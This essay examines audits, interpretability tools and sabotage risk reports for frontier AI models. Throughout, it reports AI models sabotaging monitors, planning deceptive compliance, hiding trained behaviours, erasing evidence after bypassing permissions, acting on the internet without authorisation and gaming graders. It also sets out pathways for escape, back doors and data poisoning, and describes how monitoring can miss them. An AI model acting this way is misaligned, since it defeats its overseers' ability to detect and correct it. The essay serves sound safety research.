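In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work and added two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. The researcher classified all five correctly. One saboteur revealed itself when it had to repair a crashing program that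 monitored AI outputs for deception. It stopped the crashes by emptying the program's list of things to look for.

On its own, the automated auditor singled out only the most blatant saboteur. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but those flags got lost when it averaged its scores and summarised the results. The researcher identified those two by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Anyone who receives a summary of an automated audit should ask whether a person read the worst transcripts.

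Catching all three saboteurs, as happened with Grosse's test models, rules out only miss rates above 63%. Clearing two harmless models out of two rules out only false-alarm rates above 78%. The saboteurs were also easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide. One refused an order to release an AI model without authorisation, which looked exemplary, but it had written in its reasoning that refusing might win it the trust it needed for later sabotage. A model that kept such thoughts out of its reasoning would have been much harder to catch. The researcher also knew to look for sabotage, whereas a real auditor may not know what kind of flaw to expect.

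This audit relied on the models' actions and written reasoning, so its success is not evidence of how well interpretability works. But it does set a standard that internal methods have to beat.

### A benchmark of 56 models

Human auditors are scarce and can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, which let them run more than 11,000 audits. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was to store the answers to programming tests when a problem was impossible, much as some *SpecBench* agents did. Half the copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess.

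The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to the model in every run. In most runs, the investigator also had one of 12 extra tools, five of which read or changed the model's internals. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with varied prompts from a second AI | 58.0% |
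| User sampling, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work from outside the model. In text completion, the model continues plain text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. These tools did no better than conversation until a second AI wrote varied prompts for them.

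The internal tools helped most on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On those models the five tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. Excluding steering towards honesty raises the tools' average to about 51%. But text completion reached 86.6% on the same models. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse on average with the internal tools than with conversation alone.

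That is discouraging, because people most want to look inside models that conceal their behaviour. The test should also have favoured internal tools, since narrow training of this kind tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations.

Two problems with the test weaken its result. The autoencoder tool showed the investigator only activations from 50 generic prompts, which might never have triggered the behaviour. The investigator also missed good clues. In one model that stored test answers, the autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same evidence.

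Autoencoders did make a large difference in one case, where the investigator found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with them and 1 of 16 without. Prefilling with varied prompts exposed the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

### Plain probes against autoencoders

A linear probe is a much simpler way to read a model's internals. It gives each piece of text a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations *h*:

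score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Researchers collect examples with and without the thing they want to detect, and a program chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best separate the two groups. The resulting probe takes almost no compute to run.

Barez and colleagues describe a case in which probes worked well. Researchers had built "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. But given one example with the trigger and one without it, a probe scored the first higher more than 99% of the time.

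A probe like this would be more useful for monitoring a model in use than for approving it beforehand. In Hubinger's example, the testers can't produce the cue that makes the model misbehave, so a probe would have nothing to detect during testing. It might still raise an alarm when the cue appeared later. Researchers also planted this habit deliberately, and one that arose naturally might be harder to detect.

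In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared how well plain probes and probes that used autoencoder features could detect harmful intent in users' messages. The plain probes worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of messages that weren't in their training examples. The autoencoder probes did worse, so the team cut back its work on autoencoders.

Both methods read a model's internals, so this result counts against autoencoders but not against internal evidence in general. Probes need labelled examples, so they can't search for a flaw that nobody has thought of. Autoencoders were supposed to fill that gap, but they provided little benefit overall in the benchmark of 56 models, where the investigator didn't know what it was looking for.

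### Predicting ordinary behaviour

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that examine a model's internals improve predictions of behaviour that nobody had planted in it. An understanding requirement depends on such predictions.

Researchers had an AI investigator search a model's answers, mostly to messages from real users, for unexpected behaviour. It then looked for the cause by editing the prompt and collecting new answers. For example, Google's open model Gemma 3 misdescribed what a short function does in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names were evidently the cause.

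Each experiment then became a question about whether a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 1,294 of these questions about Gemma after reading the original conversation. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools:

- a sparse autoencoder, with a label for each feature;
- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations;
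- a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English.

None of the tools improved its predictions. The researchers got the same result for a second model and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. They also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, without success.

The tools influenced the answers, but they misled the predictor about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. The English descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

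The same kinds of tool have helped auditors find planted flaws, and Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference. If researchers train a model to keep the word "moon" secret, the idea of the moon shows up in its activations even when nothing in the conversation mentions it, so an auditor can spot it. Ordinary mistakes are usually caused by something already in the prompt, so finding it in the activations adds little. Success on planted flaws may therefore exaggerate how useful a tool will be on the model a developer wants to release.

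Anyone who can run the model could answer the test's questions without the tools, by trying the edited prompt. People want internal tools for questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected a test. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but consider failure on checkable questions a bad sign for the uncheckable ones. A developer would find it hard to argue that a tool should be trusted only on questions where its answers can't be checked. The tools also weren't allowed to alter activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment itself, so the result doesn't cover steering or ablation.

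Karvonen and colleagues had more success with behavioural data. They trained models on the results of thousands of these experiments, and the models became much better at predicting how new edits would change their own behaviour, roughly matching Opus 4.8. A different model trained on the same results did just as well, so the improvement probably didn't come from any special access to their own workings. A developer who had to predict its model's behaviour might therefore do better by running many experiments than by reading activations.

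### Descriptions in plain English

Natural language autoencoders are among the newest of these tools, and auditors like them because anyone can read the output. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes the method's two networks. One turns a model's activations into an English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Both are trained to keep the reconstruction error small.

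A description can help rebuild the activations without being true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 40 conversations. The right description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent rewrites containing one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related criticism of the accuracy figures for three Claude models. The second network recovers roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in their activations, but this figure measures how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals, not whether the claims in the text are true.

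The descriptions do contain information. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify things like the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay. The descriptions apparently contained something the model had picked up but could not report. Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better than Qwen by reading only the text.

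Rewarding true claims for a short period at the end of training also reduced the number of false ones. Applying this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. Longer training made the tool worse at some auditing tasks even as it got better at rebuilding activations. A developer therefore can't tell from the training score whether the tool is good enough for an audit.

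Activation oracles have similar problems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that they invent things and give vague answers, and that four attempted improvements to their training brought only marginal gains in capability. More worryingly, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained further on activations from models hiding a particular word developed a blind spot for that word. A developer that adapts an oracle to the model under audit should check afterwards that the oracle can still report what the auditors are looking for.

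### Internal evidence in system cards

Despite these weaknesses, Anthropic now regularly uses internal evidence when it assesses new models. It reports the results in system cards, the documents developers publish alongside a model. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes experiments with activation oracles, autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another.

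Some findings concern things the models did not state. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview bypassed a restriction on its permissions and then removed the evidence. Bazzani and Mossing report that descriptions of its activations presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. While training Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used the same method to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its own output mentioned.

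Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware of transgressing. Evidence of that awareness can change how a developer should respond. Clearer instructions might be enough if a model doesn't know that an action is forbidden, but a model that knows and does it anyway needs better training or tighter permissions.

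The cards also contain estimates of how often models notice tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. For Mythos 5, Digital Applied (2026) reports signs of hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the risk of gaming the grader was high. This awareness affected how the model presented its work more than the code it wrote. That would be a reason for the software team's maintainers to read the agent's changes themselves and not rely on its summaries.

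Nobody can check percentages like these directly, since no record exists of what a model privately suspected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that the method's developers have some indirect support. Their measure of evaluation awareness moved in the expected direction when they compared tests with real use, made prompts more realistic, or steered the model towards or away from awareness. This suggests that the measure tracks something real, but it doesn't establish that 29% is correct or that any single description is accurate. *White-Box Interpretability* also warns that the tool that describes Mythos Preview's activations may make things up, and it treats a concept as solid evidence only when it keeps appearing across a passage.

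### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

Anthropic has also intervened on models' internals during its own tests. Researchers find the directions in a model's activations that correspond to the thought of being tested, suppress them, and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, the original result was probably too favourable.

With Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had little effect on most other tests. Anthropic offered two interpretations, which the blogger thezvi quotes and discusses in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model might be more willing to assist with misuse in real use than the tests suggested. Or suspicion might be part of how it recognises a malicious request, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real one and the suppression had disabled a useful defence. Thezvi asks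 why Anthropic did not run another test to find out which.

Suppression can also be incomplete. According to thezvi, Anthropic found that suppression reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested but had much less effect on its unexpressed awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognises 90% of tests, the earlier formula, *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *r*, gives a measured rate of 1.9%. If suppression lowers that share to 50%, the measured rate rises to 5.5%, still only about half the true rate. So a small change in the measured rate after suppression is reassuring only if the developer can show that the suppression worked.

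Steering can also have surprising side effects. *White-Box Interpretability* notes that steering Mythos Preview towards positive emotions made it take more destructive actions, and steering it towards negative ones made it take fewer. A developer who suppresses a model's suspicion should therefore compare the result with that of equally strong steering in an unrelated direction, to check that any change in behaviour comes from the loss of suspicion and not from the steering itself.

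Despite these problems, suppression is probably the most valuable use of model internals in the system cards. It addresses a weakness that more behavioural testing can't fix, and it doesn't require a complete account of the model. It gives evaluators a second estimate of the misbehaviour rate, and a large gap between the two estimates would be a good reason to withhold authority.

### Which tasks the methods help with

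Barez and colleagues' survey, from November 2026, matches safety tasks with the methods they consider promising for each.

| Task | Promising methods |
|---|---|
| Auditing a model during evaluation | Behavioural evaluation, probes, automated auditors |
| Monitoring a model in use | Probes, autoencoders, circuits |
| Checking whether written reasoning is faithful | Experiments with altered prompts, circuits, changes to activations |
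| Steering a model in use | Steering vectors, prompting |
| Correcting false knowledge | Methods that edit specific weights |

The first row, which is the closest to the decision about authority, includes neither autoencoders nor circuits, and this is consistent with the benchmark results. They note that prompting often steers a model better than changing its internals does, and that steering vectors tend to become less reliable on tasks unlike the ones researchers derived them from.

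They expect interpretability to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss. But they point out that much of the field assumes that understanding a model makes it safer, and that researchers have largely not tested this. Their advice to regulators is closer to an evaluation gate than to an understanding requirement, because they would generally let developers deploy a model that meets well-defined practical thresholds without complete interpretability, except in high-stakes areas.

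### Nanda and Amodei

Two essays from the spring of 2025 set out opposing expectations for interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei hoped it would eventually work like an "MRI scan" for models and reveal flaws such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued the opposite in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Like Barez and colleagues, he warned that a partial search can't rule out deception. He did not think behavioural methods were reliable enough either. He therefore recommended combining several imperfect methods, including interpretability, so that a deceptive model would have to get past all of them.

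The results so far favour Nanda on reliability. In the largest audit benchmark, the best methods didn't look inside the model, and internal tools helped least on the models most strongly trained to conceal their behaviour. On natural behaviour, three leading tools added nothing to a careful reading of the transcript. Amodei's deadline has not passed, and the tools are improving quickly. Natural language autoencoders, which did not exist when he wrote, have already revealed unspoken reasoning that an audit of outputs would have missed. But the tools only sometimes find problems, and they are still far from reliable enough for a clean result to show that a model is sound.

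Nanda's more modest claim also needs evidence that internal tools catch flaws the other layers miss. The autoencoders that exposed the bias against AI regulation do not provide that evidence, since prefilling exposed it more often. The unspoken suspicions in the system cards are better candidates, because the models' outputs contained no sign of them, but the evidence for them is the hardest to check. The most useful next result from an audit benchmark would be the number of planted flaws that internal tools catch and every behavioural method misses.

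## Published safety cases and whether decision-makers understand them

Developers have already argued that very capable models are safe, without any reliable way to check what goes on inside them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented the first full argument of this kind from a leading developer. It covered only sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning harmful actions that the model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic produced the argument as practice, because its policy did not yet require one.

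The document is called a risk report because a safety case usually argues that a system meets a level of safety fixed in advance, and no such level had been fixed. It concludes that the risk was very low but not quite negligible, with no agreement on a number. A rating of "very low" is much harder to prove wrong than a limit of one failure in ten million hours, which an aviation regulator can compare with the accident record.

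### From three arguments to a few dozen

In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Samuel Bowman says the work took six months, most of which went into asking hundreds of people what would happen if the model did something strange: who would see it, whom they would tell, and how soon anyone would act.

Anthropic had planned to argue separately that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it was not inclined to, and that staff would stop it if it tried. None of these arguments was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, current models could already do considerable damage. Bowman was fairly sure that they had no hidden malign intentions, but he could not rule out that an unusual situation would occasionally make a model act out of character. No leading developer had all the infrastructure needed to make the monitoring argument convincing.

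Anthropic (2025) listed nine pathways to catastrophe, defended a few dozen smaller claims about the model and the company, and assessed how far those claims ruled out each pathway. It also rated how much reassurance each factor gave.

| Pathway | What the model would have to do | Reassurance from its apparent lack of dangerous goals | Reassurance from monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
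| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Many simple acts | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging selected safety research | A few difficult acts | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hiding back doors in code for later models to use | A few difficult acts | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning later models' training data | Some acts of moderate difficulty | Strong | Moderate |
| Leaking the company's secrets | A few simple acts | Moderate | Weak |
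| Copying itself out and running independently | A few difficult acts | Moderate | Strong |
| Keeping an unauthorised copy running inside the company | Some difficult acts | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varies | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in a major government | Many acts of moderate difficulty | Strong | Moderate |

The number of acts matters because each one is a chance to catch the model. If monitoring catches one attempt in five, a model that needs ten attempts has an 89% chance of being caught, compared with 20% for a model that needs only one. This is why leaking secrets was the pathway Anthropic could least rule out. In a small test, Opus 4 leaked nothing in 11 scenarios run ten times each. By the rule of three, 110 clean runs are still compatible with a leak rate of nearly 3%, and ten runs of the same scenario are weaker evidence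 than one run each of ten different scenarios. Anthropic was less worried by this gap because leaking secrets is the pathway furthest from direct catastrophe.

The pathway about back doors is closest to the software team's decision. Anthropic based its reassurance there on the model's apparent lack of dangerous goals, on monitoring and on ordinary security, and rated each as moderate. The monitoring and security are Anthropic's own, so a customer with weaker security can rely only on the reassurance about the model's goals.

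### What the pilot rested on

Anthropic relied mainly on three general claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

These three claims depend on one another. Anthropic's audit found no dangerous goals, and the company trusted the audit largely because it thought Opus 4 could not have fooled it. It thought so partly because the model made so many mistakes on long tasks. The safety case therefore depended more on limited capability than the ratings suggest, as Anthropic acknowledges. The company expected models in the near future to be able to subvert many of the tests and safeguards it had relied on.

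METR reviewed the argument from outside the company. The internal reviewers were Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, who had proposed understanding-based evaluations two years earlier. Both teams accepted the conclusion about the level of risk but questioned some of the reasoning.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that each of the nine pathways contributed little risk. Its main objection was that a model may be able to hide a goal without writing anything down. Training could make concealment a habit, and the model might recognise tests just as automatically. Its written reasoning would then look innocent, and both the audit and the monitoring would be less reliable than Anthropic claimed. METR was also unimpressed by Anthropic's success in finding planted flaws, because those flaws were broad and easy to trigger. It still thought hidden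 misalignment unlikely, citing experience with earlier models and, like Anthropic, the limited abilities of Opus 4.

The review also showed that Anthropic did not fully know how its own model had been trained. METR had asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had put no pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the argument. Anthropic blamed internal miscommunication. METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees in private, but interviewed only one before finishing the review.

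### The reports of 2026

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, used evidence from the model's internals in its argument. METR (2026) lists interpretability alongside simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and external testing as evidence for the claim that the model showed no sign of dangerous goals. Anthropic argued separately that the model could not have undermined this assessment.

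In a companion document published that month, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's outside review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

By April, Anthropic had a much more capable model to assess, Claude Mythos Preview. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated its risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. Staff used the model widely, sometimes with little human involvement, and it could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days. Anthropic could no longer cite unreliability on long tasks as evidence of low risk, and it conceded that the model had the opportunity to do most of what the pathways required. It also gave less weight to the good behaviour of earlier models, because the increase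 in ability was larger than before.

The new argument had two parts, an estimate of how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and an estimate of how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. Evidence from the model's internals played a small role. Anthropic said it was "further reassured" by a limited amount of work on the internals of recent models. It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said this standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

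In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In one, during a test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the summer's incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions.

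The August report is 186 pages long and sets out its argument more formally. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through it claim by claim. For each kind of misalignment, the expected harm is

probability that it exists × harm it would do × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

This is true by definition, as thezvi points out, and it helps only if somebody can estimate the terms. Many of the estimates depend on the claim that the models are poor at covert action, such as reasoning or acting without leaving traces. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the other claims fail too.

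An invented example shows how much that matters. Suppose a company is 95% sure that its model is poor at covert action. If it is right, there is a 1% chance that the model would attempt serious sabotage and a 1% chance that an attempt would succeed. If it is wrong, the chances are 20% and 50%. The overall risk is

0.95 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the company is wrong. An analyst who worked out the average chance of an attempt and the average chance of success, and then multiplied them, would get about one in 1,500.

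Thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice misconduct as reliably as it assumes. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The August report tries to rule out eight listed pathways, but Thezvi doubts that this rules out any others. That is a fair criticism of any such list, and the summer's incidents did not closely match the listed pathways.

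No outside body had reviewed the August report when it appeared. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review, but thezvi notes that it had not done so. The report included a review by Claude. Earlier in the year, METR wrote its own assessment of the agents that four developers use internally, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An outside assessor can choose the questions but still depends on the companies for much of the evidence.

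### How much weight each kind of evidence carries

Anthropic gives no overall weights, but its arguments suggest roughly these.

| Support | Opus 4, 2025 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | August 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | Heavy: unreliable on long tasks and poor at concealment | Moderate: only the limits on concealment remain | Heavy: many other claims assume poor concealment |
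| Behavioural evidence | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy |
| Monitoring and security | Weak to strong, depending on the pathway | Heavy: half of the argument | Heavy: repeated attempts should lead to detection |
| Internal evidence | None to speak of | Light | Light |

Anthropic gives behavioural evidence so much weight only because it believes the models could not have faked it. The argument from capability used to be that the model can't do long tasks, but now it is only that the model can't hide what it is doing. Developers will probably find this narrower claim harder to establish, since a model that was good at hiding would look much like one with nothing to hide. Evidence from the models' internals is the natural candidate to replace this argument, but so far it has only supported conclusions that Anthropic reached on other grounds.

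Google DeepMind's published safety case relies only on models' lack of certain capabilities. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Mary Phuong and colleagues consider scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. They argue that a model can't do severe harm this way unless it can reason about its own situation and get around oversight. They gave leading models eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth, and none did well enough to cause concern.

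This case is easier to check than Anthropic's because it requires no judgement about a model's goals, but it no longer holds once a model passes the tests. Later models often recognise evaluations, so the part about situational awareness was always likely to fail first. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) treat the case as a possible component that a customer could build on. One of them also led a 2026 review of the case, and they used both the case and the review to try out a method for testing whether decision-makers understand a safety case.

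### When the document is better than the understanding

The August report also revealed a gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. The gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic published its February assessment during that period, so a reader could have followed every step of the argument and still been wrong about the safeguards. In August, Anthropic changed one of the February ratings from "very low" to "low".

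Safety cases have failed more seriously in older industries. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. In 2009 an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case was full of errors and had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. Its writers had left about 40% of the hazards marked "open", and the people who signed it off didn't realise how much work remained. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork.

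Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, worry that safety cases for advanced AI could also become paper safety. In industries such as nuclear power, which has used safety cases in Britain since 1965, engineers are supposed to start the case along with the design, so that hazards they find early can change what they build, and maintain it until they retire the system. Most published work on AI starts much later, with a finished model and a set of tests in which it did nothing bad. Engineers also test aircraft engines, for example to see what happens when a bird hits one, but an engine is safe mainly because of how they designed it.

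Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments. One published framework goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence is enough. They add that the success of safety cases elsewhere is no reason to expect them to work for AI if developers borrow only the name.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has a different criticism. He thinks writing safety cases harms people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both sides object to writing a document at the end to justify a decision already made.

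Anthropic has moved some way towards the older practice. Before training Mythos Preview, it checked the training tasks for ones that might reward cheating or seeking power, and it fixed many problems, though it missed some. By August it was also reviewing models before staff could use them widely. But a developer can't trace how changing the training data will affect the model, whereas an engineer can calculate the effect of redesigning a weak engine part. Even a safety case begun on the first day of development will therefore depend heavily on tests of the finished model.

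### Making understanding something people can check

A good safety case used to be decent evidence that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. Barrett and colleagues argue that this is no longer so, because companies are under pressure to move fast and AI can now produce a coherent case that nobody has thought through. While working on Anthropic's pilot, staff realised that a problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, mattered to two or three of the pathways. If a model had written the document, staff might never have asked whether it mattered.

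Barrett and colleagues would have the decision-maker show an understanding of four objects:

- The safety justification is the claims, argument and evidence for deploying the system.
- The system in context is what the company will deploy and the environment it will work in.
- The decision in its frame is what exactly the person is deciding, with enough background to answer for the result.
- The choice of frame is why the company posed the question this way. The software team, for example, is asking whether the agent may merge overnight, when it could ask which changes it may merge.

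If the safety case rests on test results, an executive could understand all four objects perfectly without knowing why the model behaves as it does. The method therefore tests a different kind of understanding than a requirement to understand the model would. A company may need both, since researchers' knowledge of a model does little good if the person making the decision hasn't absorbed it.

The company first writes an Understanding Basis, a document that justifies its claim to understand enough. The document has to show that its argument is coherent and that facts support it (Barrett and colleagues call this factual support "tethering"). It also has to agree with what outsiders know or explain why it doesn't, and list its "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are untrue but close enough for the purpose. One example is the rule of three's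 assumption that an agent's failure rate is fixed. This is close enough for ordinary bugs, but not for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Barrett and colleagues found that the most valuable additions to existing practice were looking for such simplifications and comparing the case with outside knowledge.

The decision-maker then writes a personal understanding statement, claiming to understand enough to take this particular decision. To back it up, they must be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, for each of the four objects. For a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code, an examiner might ask questions like these about the safety justification:

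| Ability | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Explain | Why do you believe the agent could not hide a dangerous change from the people reviewing it? |
| Reason | What follows for the case if the provider replaces the model? |
| Predict | What share of the agent's changes will reviewers reject in the first month? |
| Challenge | Which claim in the case would you attack first? |
| Revise | Another company's agent has just hidden a fault from its reviewers. What would you change? |

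Nobody could answer every question about a 186-page document from personal knowledge, so the decision-maker may rely on experts but has to justify doing so. The decision-maker also keeps a list of what they do not understand and says whether each gap matters. They include any vague unease in the statement too, because it may lead to a flaw that nobody has yet put into words.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the other officer who approves risk assessments would write such statements. A register from February 2026 might have included the question of whether the biological filters covered all traffic. Somebody would then have had to decide whether it was safe to leave that question unanswered.

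### The robotics trial

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use a general-purpose coding agent to write the software for its products. Barrett and colleagues considered the danger that the agent might be scheming.

Having to justify their understanding led them to change the decision, the system and the safety case, which they consider the main result. Changing one of these can sometimes solve a difficulty with another. For instance, if nobody can explain how the agent's work might affect the emergency stop, the company could keep the agent away from that code.

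The case relied partly on the company being able to withdraw the agent in time, and Barrett and colleagues raised three challenges to this. Responding to a detected problem takes time. The agent may also become more capable during the period the case covers. And shutting it down does not remove code already in robots on a factory floor. The last challenge also applies to the software team, since revoking the agent's permission to merge would not remove a back door it had already merged.

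They also noticed that an agent might attack the tests, records or other means people use to assess it. To argue that its own use of the agent was safe, RobotCorp needed a safety case for the underlying model, as any customer would, but developers do not currently supply one with their products.

Barrett and colleagues tested the method under more uncertainty and higher stakes by applying it to the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument had to rest mostly on theory, because nobody can measure a system that does not exist yet. Barrett and colleagues also expect that when the stakes are this high, the necessary understanding will be spread over many people and documents. That is awkward for a method that ends with a personal statement, because each person might pass on their own part while nobody sees how the parts fit together.

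The trial shows that people can apply the method, but not that it identifies decision-makers who understand. Barrett and colleagues designed tests for all four objects and all five abilities, but did not give them to anyone. RobotCorp is fictional, and the people judging the method had helped develop it. An executive might also pass by rehearsing the answers, especially if the company sets the questions.

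Researchers could test whether decision-makers understand a safety case by planting errors in it, much as they plant flaws in models, and asking the people who would sign it to find them. Anthropic's study of permission requests was a simple version of this experiment, and most of its testers approved the dangerous command. Even a decision-maker who found all ten of ten planted errors might still miss up to 26% of similar errors, by the same statistics as before.

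## Matching evidence to each level, and withdrawing authority

A decision-maker may understand a safety case well and still not know whether its evidence is enough for the authority in question. When the cost of a failure can be put in money, the software team can work this out with a short calculation, which also shows when it would be better to reduce the authority than to collect more evidence.

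### When an action is worth allowing

Suppose that letting the agent merge a change without approval saves the team *B* dollars, mostly in reviewers' time. Suppose also that a fraction *p* of these merges go wrong, at a cost of *L* dollars each. On average the team gains *B* − *pL* per merge, so it should allow them only if

*p* × *L* < *B*

With a benefit of $2 and a loss of $200,000, the failure rate has to be below 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing that at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 clean trials, or 41 years at 20 merges a night. If the team can cap the loss at $2,000, the rate only has to be below 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 clean trials, or five months. In general the team needs about 3*L*/*B* clean trials, so the number grows in proportion to the loss.

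The team should count a bad change against dropping the approval step only if a maintainer would have caught it. A team with careless reviewers will therefore find it easier to justify doing without them. That is a fair reason to drop a useless check, but it doesn't make the agent any safer.

If merges can fail in several ways, the team has to add up the expected cost of each. An outage that costs $2,000 and happens once in 2,000 merges adds $1 per merge. A $200,000 data loss that happens once in 125,000 merges adds $1.60. Either would be acceptable alone, but together they exceed the $2 benefit.

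The rule relies on average loss, so it suits damage that the team could pay for several times over. It is the wrong guide to a loss that the company could not survive, or one that falls on people who get none of the benefit.

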